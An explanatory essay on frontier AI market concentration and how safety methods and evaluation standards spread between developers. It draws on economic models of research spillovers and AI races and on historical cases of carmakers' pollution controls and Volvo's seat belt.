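# Market concentration and the spread of AI safety methods and evaluation standards

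## The frontier AI market and what can spread within it

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The market for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models has few sellers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI". These frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, also produce much of the knowledge about how to test such models and make them safe. Researchers still disagree about whether having so few firms slows or speeds the spread of that knowledge to other companies. Answering that question requires a measure of concentration and a clear idea of what would have to spread.

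### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

If four companies hold 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent of a hypothetical market, the squares of their shares are 1,225, 900, 400 and 225, which add up to an HHI of 2,750. If eight companies hold 12.5 percent each, every square is 156.25 and the HHI is 1,250. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.6 for the first market and 8 for the second.

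The US antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, use the index to screen mergers. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume a merger between competitors unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market (JD Supra, *What You Need to Know*). The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the HHI thresholds at 2,500 and a rise of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Many lawyers expected the Trump administration to drop the stricter 2023 version, but according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), the heads of both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that it remains in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats it as current.

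A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. In the four-firm market, even a merger of the two smallest companies would add 600 points and bring the HHI to 3,350, so every possible merger would trigger the presumption. In the eight-firm market, a merger would add 312.5 points and bring the HHI to 1,562.5, and the merged firm would hold 25 percent, so no presumption would arise. The threshold applies only to mergers, so a company that wins a large share by making better products does not break a rule merely because its market has a high HHI.

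### Concentration layer by layer

AI models depend on a chain of other markets, some more concentrated than others. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds strong concentration in chips and cloud computing. In 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most models. That share alone puts the HHI at 8,100 or more. The three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power, held 74 percent of their market that year, so the HHI was at least 1,825 even if their shares were equal. Both market shares are three years old, and Goldstein and Salib point out that AMD, Intel and Google have been trying to take business from Nvidia.

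Market shares for models are harder to find, as the OECD concedes. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) reproduces an estimate of spending on generative AI in 2023: 39 percent went to OpenAI's ChatGPT, 30 percent to Microsoft's products and 7 percent to Google. The market has changed too much for these figures to describe 2026, but they show that the index depends heavily on which companies are counted as one firm. Counted separately, the three contribute 2,470 points. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was a large investor in OpenAI. If those two are counted as one firm with 69 percent, the total rises to 4,810.

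The OECD defines an AI Economic Frontier, which developers reach by offering the best available quality for at least one price. The number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and most stay there for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47, and the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent. These figures suggest a contested market, though the OECD brief also calls it "highly oligopolistic".

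A cheap model of middling quality can be on the OECD's line if nothing better sells at its price. The eight developers on the line are therefore not all at the limit of capability, where Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies. A lower price per unit of text also doesn't always mean a lower bill, since AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, process far more text for each task.

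The brief gives no market shares for applications, the products that businesses and consumers use. It instead lists the risks of default settings, bundling with existing software, and markets tipping towards a single provider in important uses.

### Whether the frontier will narrow

Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration, though they expect intense competition among slightly less capable ones. They reason that training a model has a large fixed cost, while answering each request costs much less. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train in 2022 and Google's first Gemini model about $630 million, and the training cost of the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. The company with the most customers can spread this cost most widely (economies of scale). It can also adapt one model to copyediting, programming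 and health advice instead of training three (economies of scope).

Some legal scholars go further and call AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib attribute this view chiefly to Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, and reject it after comparing the fixed cost of training with the size of the market. On their rough figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run brings in over $10 billion. If two companies each trained such a model and divided the customers, total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. A single firm would still be cheaper, so the market strictly meets the definition of a natural monopoly. But their argument rests on the waste being modest and the revenue being enough to cover both companies' costs.

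They add that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the training cost of a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which far outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million, though critics object that this figure excludes the research behind the final training run. They also argue that network effects are weaker than in social media because recent progress comes more from training models on engineered problems with checkable answers than from user data. Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, but two entrants, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook it.

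The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Vipra and Korinek also expect fierce competition behind the leaders, and *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) summary of their later work, counted 14 companies whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. The camps disagree about how long a lead lasts and how much customers will pay for it. The summary describes an "intelligence feedback loop" that could prolong the lead, in which the best developer uses its own AI to build the next generation sooner.

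Recent contracts also put the essay's cost figures in doubt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, regardless of how much it uses. The money pays for serving customers as well as for training, but the obligation is economically a fixed cost because it does not shrink when sales do. A newcomer to the frontier may have to take on something similar. The expectation that the frontier will have few firms therefore looks sound, though the evidence that it will shrink to one is much weaker.

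Fast following depends largely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Goldstein and Salib put these models about six months behind the frontier. They cite a magazine article from November 2024, so the figure gives only the order of magnitude of the gap in late 2026. If it is about right, anyone with enough computing power will have access to a dangerous capability about six months after it first appears at one of four companies. A safety method would have to spread at least as fast to be in place by then, and some methods, such as a filter on a company's own servers, do not affect a user who runs the model elsewhere.

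### Few firms and weak rivalry

The HHI measures how many firms share a market and how evenly, but not how hard they compete. Eight companies that fix prices together have a low score even though they aren't competing. Two companies that sell near-identical products have a high score, but they can undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of the next sale, which economists call Bertrand competition. INET likened the 2024 model market to this, and some observers reported that the leading developers hardly covered their running costs.

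The number of firms in a market and the strength of their rivalry can both affect safety. When there are few firms, a safety method has few places to originate, but few companies have to be persuaded to use it. Strong rivalry gives a company reason to hide anything that gives it an edge and to resent testing that delays a release, but the company may also adopt a rival's method quickly if customers ask for it. The frontier mostly looks like a market with few firms and strong rivalry, so all of these effects can occur there at once.

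The large technology companies also hold stakes in developers they compete with. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and had commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). The stake had fallen to 24 percent by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relies on press coverage of Microsoft's regulatory filing.

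When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus cited by Lichtenberg. Amazon also owns notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but an ownership cap prevents this for now. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, so it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic while selling AI products itself.

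aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that these holdings align the companies' incentives, softening competition without any agreement between them. The mechanism is plausible, since an investor in two rivals gains less when one takes a customer from the other. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and its founders keep control, so the shareholders with this weaker incentive to compete cannot set the company's policy. Their practical leverage comes from renting Anthropic its computing power and from their cloud marketplaces. Cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The prospectus warns that the cloud providers may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their own competing products. Knowledge of safety practice could in principle leak the same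 way, but the warning is about commercial harm and is not evidence that this happens.

### What spreads, and in what steps

Diffusion is the spread of a method or practice from the firm that first has it to others. Three sorts of thing can spread between AI companies:

- Safety methods are techniques that make a model less likely to cause harm, such as a training procedure, a filter on inputs and outputs, or a tool for inspecting the model.
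- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They become an evaluation standard when companies agree on how to run them and report the results, so that one company's figures can stand beside another's.
- Organisational practices include the rules on who may stop a release, how staff report incidents, and the safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them.

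Safety methods, evaluation standards and organisational practices each spread through disclosure, access and adoption. Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It discloses the filter by telling others that it exists and how it works. A rival then needs access to whatever the description leaves out, which might include the training examples or specialists who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. The rival adopts the filter when it decides to run it on its own product, accepting the extra computing and the refusal of some harmless requests. A paper can complete the disclosure without providing access or leading to adoption. An organisational practice needs little access, since anyone can copy a written policy, but adoption may be only nominal if nobody in the copying company has the authority to enforce it.

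Developers can also limit access to a model deliberately. According to aicentral, in 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members use it to find security flaws and share technical information and best practices. Knowledge of how to defend systems could spread quickly within the group, but companies outside it had access to neither the model nor what members shared. The OECD cites the release, which Anthropic restricted for cybersecurity reasons, as an example of early partnerships conferring an undue competitive advantage.

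In a more concentrated market, fewer companies need to adopt a method for it to cover most sales. In the invented four-firm market, a method used by the two largest companies covers 65 percent of sales. With eight equal firms, six would have to adopt it to reach that level. A monopolist's method covers the whole market as soon as the monopolist adopts it, and there are no other companies for it to spread to. But if the two largest of the four firms decline a method, 65 percent of the market goes without it.

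The speed of diffusion is also separate from the amount of safety work that companies do. Suppose the leader in one market develops ten useful methods a year and keeps each secret for two years, while the leader in another develops two a year and publishes each within a month. After two years, followers in the first market have none of their leader's methods and followers in the second have about four. A year later, followers in the first market have ten and those in the second have about six, even though the first leader still takes much longer to share each method. Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power can be good for innovation because profits pay for research. Their argument is about capability and price, and it would apply to safety only if companies spent the profits on safety work. Comparing companies' safety practices on a single date cannot separate the speed of diffusion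 from the amount of safety work, since a company may lack a method because nobody disclosed it or because the company never worked on the problem. Restructuring the market would change both, possibly in opposite directions.

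## When a company gains from sharing or adopting a safety method

A company that develops a safety method can keep it secret, give it to chosen rivals or publish it. Sharing takes staff time and gives up an advantage, but it also makes an accident at a rival less likely. An accident at one AI company can hurt all of them, because customers may lose trust in AI products generally and governments may restrict every developer. The number of companies affects how much of this benefit the sharing company gets.

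### Sharing with one rival or with everyone

Suppose N companies of equal size split the loss L from any serious accident equally, whoever caused it, and one of them has a safety method. Each rival that adopts the method cuts the yearly probability of an accident by d, which lowers the industry's expected yearly loss by dL. The company with the method bears 1/N of that loss, so sharing with one rival is worth dL/N a year to it, and sharing with all N − 1 rivals is worth dL(N − 1)/N.

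Suppose dL is $200 million and the method is obsolete after a year, so only one year's benefit counts. Helping each rival install it costs the holder $40 million. Publishing it in a form everyone can use costs $160 million once.

| Companies | Value of sharing with one rival | Worth $40 million? | Value of publishing | Worth $160 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 million | Yes | $100 million | No |
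| 4 | $50 million | Yes | $150 million | No |
| 10 | $20 million | No | $180 million | Yes |

In this example, concentration therefore favours selective sharing and discourages publication. With ten companies, the holder refuses to spend $40 million on help that would save the industry $200 million, because it would receive only $20 million of the saving. The rival would pay up to $20 million for the method. The other eight companies would benefit too, but each would rather let someone else pay.

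The result for publication depends on each additional company adding risk of its own. If universal adoption instead saved the industry $800 million however many companies there were, dL would be $800 million divided by N. Publishing would then be worth $200 million with two companies, $150 million with four and $72 million with ten, so it would exceed its $160 million cost only with two. The original assumption fits better if more developers means more dangerous systems, rather than the same amount of AI use spread over more suppliers.

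The result also depends on the loss being split equally. Suppose there are four companies, and the one that causes an accident bears 70 percent of the loss while the other three bear 10 percent each. A rival that adopts the method then gains $140 million, but the holder gains only $20 million, which no longer covers the $40 million cost. Strict liability therefore gives companies more reason to adopt a method but less reason to give it away.

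Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that part of the loss would fall on the whole industry, because customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the safety of one product. Careless companies can therefore also free-ride on the standards of careful ones. Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy, so he has an interest in finding that the market fails.

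### Methods that customers reward

Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Chatbots that invent facts mainly hurt customers, and a company that solved this problem would win business from its rivals. Rivals would be eager to adopt its method, but the company would lose its advantage by sharing it.

The incentives are nearly the opposite for methods that prevent rare catastrophes. Customers seldom choose a product because it is less likely to help someone build a weapon, so a company loses little by disclosing a method that prevents this. But a rival also gains few customers by adopting the method, and the cost may be considerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It is therefore harder to get companies to adopt these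 methods than to disclose them.

Trout thinks developers neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes. He relies on indirect evidence from press reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey doesn't show how much companies would spend on safety research in a less competitive market.

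### Research that leaks to rivals

Spillover, the part of the benefit of one firm's research that reaches other firms without payment, can also weaken companies' incentive to do research in the first place. The standard analysis, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), examines whether two competing firms would do more research if they planned it together, which American and European antitrust rules already permitted.

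In the model, each firm first chooses an amount of research, x, and then how much to produce. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. Firm 1's cost per unit is A − x₁ − βx₂. Each unit of its own research lowers this cost by 1, and each unit of its rival's research lowers it by β, the spillover, which lies between 0 and 1. Research costs γx²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

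If each firm chooses its research to maximise its own profit, it does this much:

x* = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the firms choose research to maximise their combined profit but still compete on sales, each does this much:

x̂ = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Dividing the top and bottom of x* by (2 − β), and those of x̂ by (1 + β), leaves a − A on top of both. The bottom is then 4.5bγ/(2 − β) − (1 + β) for separate research and 4.5bγ/(1 + β) − (1 + β) for joint research. Joint research is therefore larger exactly when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, or when β is above one half.

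The threshold of one half comes from how the firms compete. A firm's output rises by 2/(3b) when its own unit cost falls by one, and falls by 1/(3b) when its rival's does. One unit of research by firm 1 cuts its own cost by one and firm 2's cost by β, so it changes firm 2's output by (2β − 1)/(3b). Research therefore helps the rival when β is above one half and hurts it when β is below, so partners who care about each other's profits do more research in the first case and less in the second.

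The table applies the formulas to the invented values a = 100, A = 40, b = 1 and γ = 2. The last row uses d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formula for two firms that also set their output together, as a monopolist would.

| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research and sales | 15.8 | 52.6 | 10.5 | 52.6 |
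| Joint research, separate sales | 9.5 | 47.6 | 18.8 | 62.5 |
| Joint research and sales | 11.0 | 36.6 | 22.7 | 50.4 |

With a large spillover, full collusion produces the most research, because the firms keep more of the gains, but the least output for customers. Output is highest when firms cooperate on research but still compete with each other. With a small spillover, firms that don't cooperate at all produce the most research and the most output. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the ranking for small spillovers and reported that Kotaro Suzumura had extended the results to markets with more than two firms.

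The erratum suggests that basic research spills over more than applied development. General knowledge about how to test for a dangerous capability may therefore be above the threshold, while work on fitting a filter to one company's product may be below it. Trout likewise suspects that companies do too little exploratory safety research, while they have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He does not measure the spillovers from safety research, but infers that they are large from studies of other intangible assets, such as algorithms.

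The model covers only research that cuts production costs, so it leaves out accidents and harm to outsiders, which matter for safety methods. It also treats the spillover as fixed, but a company chooses the size of the spillover when it decides whether to publish. If firms in the model could choose, neither would give its research away, because lowering its rival's costs always reduces its own sales. A reason to share has to come from outside the model, such as a fee, a favour in return or the shared accident loss. Later papers, including *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates* (Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders, 2003), no longer treat the spillover as fixed.

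### Market power and the reward for new methods

Economists disagree about whether market power helps innovation. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), argued that large companies with some market power drive innovation because they can pay for research and keep the gains. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), replied that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention, since the new profit partly replaces profit it already earns.

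Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at price P, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 40. A monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. In a competitive market, companies sell at cost before the invention and earn no profit. An inventor with exclusive rights can then sell 40 units at just under 60 and earn about 800. The inventor can also earn 800 by licensing the invention to every rival for 20 a unit, and the invention then spreads at once.

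But if rivals can copy the invention for free, the price falls to 40 and the inventor earns nothing, while the monopolist still gains 500. Arrow's argument therefore depends on some protection against copying, and Schumpeter's is stronger where copying is easy. A published safety method is often easy to copy, so a company in a very competitive market may have little commercial reason to develop one unless it can keep the method secret.

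Fixed costs also support Schumpeter's view. Trout points out that much safety research costs the same whether a company has many customers or few, so it is worth less to each company as competition divides the market. He concedes that the evidence from pollution control is mixed. A 1986 study found that concentrated industries invested more in it, but later work contradicted this.

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt combined the two arguments in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They compared the patents of British companies from 1973 to 1994 with the strength of competition in each industry, and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, a pattern called an inverted U. They explain this by the technology gap between companies. Stronger competition encourages companies with similar technology to innovate, because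 they profit less if they don't get ahead, but it discourages a company that is far behind, because the reward for catching up is smaller. Additional competition therefore increases innovation in weakly competitive industries, where more companies are level, and discourages it in strongly competitive ones, where a leader and a laggard are more common.

Aghion and his co-authors measured competition by profit margins, not by the number of companies. An industry with few firms but intense rivalry, as the AI frontier mostly appears to be, can therefore fall well toward the high-competition end of their curve. If its leading developers are close in capability, they still have strong reasons to innovate. But their desire to get ahead supports safety research only where safety wins customers. Patents also show only who invented something, not how quickly others adopted it.

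Adoption also depends on the adopter's expertise. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, which comes largely from its own research. Suppose a developer discloses 80 percent of what matters about a method. A rival that can use 90 percent of the disclosure gets 72 percent of the method, while a rival that can use half gets 40 percent. The effective spillover is above one half for the first rival and below one half for the second.

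Companies need specialists to use published safety research, which gives them a reason to do their own research even when they can read everyone else's. This need also limits how much publication helps in a fragmented market. Ten small companies without safety teams may learn less from a paper than three large companies that have them.

### Races to the most capable system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition in which taking more care over safety slows a team down. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success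 is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(en) as long as μ is smaller than en.

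When μ and e both equal 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Adding a team doesn't change the benefit of a shortcut, but it makes any given team less likely to win and bear the consequences.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team takes only the risks it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. The gap between teams is usually smaller when there are more of them, and the risk at the same values rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. Information about capability therefore makes this race more dangerous than complete ignorance does.

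When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 percent if μ is 5, where capability matters much more than shortcuts. Only teams with low capability take risks in this version, and such a team rarely wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model the sharing of safety methods, but their formula can give a rough estimate of its effect. If a shared method halved the speed that teams lose at each level of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. In the race between five ignorant teams, the risk would fall from 80 to 60 percent. But a team that kept the method to itself would be ahead of its rivals at any given level of safety, so it would also have a reason not to share.

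In later models, additional competitors still mostly add risk, though these models make different assumptions about what companies choose and what they can observe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Dziuda suggests, in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support them, since firms in a less crowded race may spend part of any additional resources on safety.

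*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how market structure affects a lab's willingness to delay. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a rule that bound all labs, the required reduction would be only r, because no lab would fall behind.

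With three labs, the racing threshold is about 8.3 percent a month and the common threshold is 0.25 percent. Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. These figures are not forecasts, because he took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would use half their computing power to make models more capable.

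In the main version of Gan's model, each additional lab gives the others one more rival to beat and leaves each lab bearing a smaller share of the danger it creates. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows. Total risk still rose with each additional lab in the cases he calculated, which went up to five labs.

Gan's results also suggest that better safety methods may help less than expected. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. He finds a much larger benefit if all labs immediately publish their capability research, because nobody can then get ahead. Delayed or partial publication would revive some of the race, and publishing only safety findings would not remove the prize for being first.

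The models differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if a company credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and may otherwise speed up. A company that adopts a costly safety practice on its own therefore can't count on others following.

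*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues do because it studies a different kind, whether a rival has stopped developing. In its model of two firms, a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, the race ends at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster. But faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the difficulty that firms see a rival's internal capabilities only after a delay.

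Evaluation standards can supply both kinds of information. Companies can use comparable capability scores to see how close their rivals are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge raises the risk. If companies also publish comparable reports on safety practice, each can see whether its rivals are being careful, which can make it easier to be careful too.

### What the theories would lead one to observe

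If companies share safety methods because an accident at one company hurts them all, we would expect them to share more after an accident that damages the whole industry. We would also expect private exchanges to be most common among small groups of large companies, and publication to increase with the number of companies only if newcomers bring substantial new risks.

The spillover model implies that companies will run joint projects on basic methods and tests, and keep product-specific work separate. Under Schumpeter's argument, companies with larger market shares and secure profits should do more safety research that rivals can easily copy. Under Arrow's, companies without an established lead should invest more when they can protect or license their methods. If the inverted U holds, developers of similar capability should produce more new methods than distant followers, especially methods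 that customers value. If absorptive capacity is the main constraint, companies with strong safety teams should adopt published methods sooner than other companies, even when both have free access.

The race models imply that companies test for less time and spend less on safety work when a rival catches up or a new competitor enters. Fudenberg and Koh's model also implies that companies show more restraint when they can quickly verify that their rivals are doing the same.

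If companies published less as competition grew, they might be racing, or they might be unable to profit from methods that others copy. Comparing methods that win customers with methods meant to prevent rare catastrophes would help to tell these explanations apart. Fear of copying should mainly reduce publication of the methods that win customers, while racing should reduce the time and computing power that companies spend on preventing catastrophes, whether or not they publish their methods.

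## Evidence from cars, banks and nuclear power

Frontier AI companies have sold their models for only a few years, so there is little history for testing theories about sharing and adoption. Carmakers, banks and nuclear plant operators have much longer histories. American carmakers shared their pollution controls and may have delayed them by doing so. Volvo let its rivals copy a better seat belt, but many were slow to use it. Banks installed cash machines in many separate local markets, so economists could compare concentrated markets with others. Nuclear operators set up a system for inspecting each other's plants after an accident threatened all of them.

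### The carmakers' pollution agreement

By the early 1950s cars were known to be a main source of smog. On 1 July 1955 the American carmakers signed a cross-licence, which let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. They also exchanged technical data through a committee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. But no company could release information about a device, or announce that it would use one, unless the others agreed, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), an opinion by the federal judge who heard later lawsuits over the agreement.

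The agreement gave every member access to every device but removed most of the reason to be first. A company that invented a better device could not charge the other members for it, or advertise a cleaner car until they agreed. A company that did no research would still get the others' devices for free. The slowest company could also delay the rest. Suppose four companies would have a device ready after one, two, three and four years. If they act separately, the first cleaner car goes on sale after one year, but if all of them must agree, it may take four.

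In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's spillover model, firms that plan together can do more research, but the model assumes that research cuts production costs. With a complete spillover (β = 1) and the same invented values as before, each firm does 8.6 units of research if it plans alone and 24 if the firms plan together. A pollution control, by contrast, made a car more expensive, and most of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. Companies that maximised their combined profit therefore had a reason to delay the devices together.

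On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls or in buying patents on them. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a report on the filing, describes the main example, a General Motors device that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the customer $5 to $10 and was on all cars from the 1963 models onwards. The department claimed that the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait.

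The department also alleged that executives had falsely claimed it was technologically impossible to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, and that the carmakers introduced the controls only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. If so, outsiders restored some of the pressure that the agreement had removed. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the suit would discourage joint work on pollution, which the government had encouraged.

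No court decided whether the companies had delayed anything. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), and the companies settled after eight months of negotiation without admitting a violation. States and cities then sued, alleging delays of between one and seven model years, depending on the device and the place. But they conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay. To decide whether he could grant a remedy, Judge Real assumed, without finding, that the companies had agreed to delay. He held that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself and dismissed the suits.

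In 1976, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs. It reasoned that the harm the plaintiffs wanted to undo was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter digest *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The case is therefore good evidence that companies can combine free sharing with a veto over each other's announcements, but weaker evidence of how much delay this caused.

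### What the consent decree changed

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. An appendix to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reproduces it. The court gave the carmakers 120 days to leave the cross-licence and ordered them to license the existing patents under it royalty-free to anyone who asked. The trade association also had to let outsiders copy its recent technical reports, provided the outsiders offered the carmakers licences on reasonable terms for any resulting inventions.

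The court required more separation for new research. It prohibited the carmakers from agreeing on installation dates, restricting publicity about their research, cross-licensing future patents or jointly deciding what an outside inventor's patent was worth. For ten years, they also could not exchange confidential applied research, or file joint statements about whether they could meet a proposed standard unless a regulator gave written permission. A regulator would hear from each company separately, so one company could admit a standard was feasible when another said it was not.

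Under the decree, the carmakers could still exchange basic research, information about test methods, and test results for advanced prototypes. They could therefore agree on how to measure emissions while competing to reduce them.

The government later decided that some of the restrictions on sharing were unnecessary. The court approved a first attempt to let parts of the decree lapse, but cancelled that approval in 1981 because the parties had not followed the required procedure, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then dropped the ban on exchanging confidential research and expressly allowed lawful joint development, but kept the ban on agreed delays for another five years.

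By 1973 even the plaintiffs suing the carmakers said the companies were "competing like crazy". But Congress had also tightened emission limits in 1970, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the decree.

Like the car market of the 1950s, the frontier AI market has few firms and a product that can harm people who never bought it. Regulators also depend on AI developers to tell them which precautions are feasible. If AI companies shared their safety methods but needed each other's consent to announce or use them, they could create the same problem as the carmakers did, with the slowest company deciding when the others could act. Sharing without that veto would prevent this, but would still weaken the reward for being first.

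When companies claim that a method does not work, outsiders might find it harder to show otherwise in AI than in the car industry. An independent engineer could buy a car, attach a device and measure the exhaust. An outside company can sell a filter for an AI model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot retrain or inspect a closed model without the developer's permission.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo also let rivals use a safety invention for free, but it acted alone. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point belt, which holds the chest and hips and fastens with one hand. The company applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958, according to the German patent office (DPMA) in *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, and introduced the belt in 1959.

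Volvo is popularly said to have immediately given away its three-point seatbelt patent and saved a million lives. Sources agree that other carmakers could use the design without paying, but they describe the legal arrangement differently. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says the patent was "given for free to the world", while Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* says the company waived its rights. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls it an "open patent" on which Volvo did not pursue royalties. An owner who merely doesn't collect royalties may be able to demand them later, which an owner who has given up the patent cannot do.

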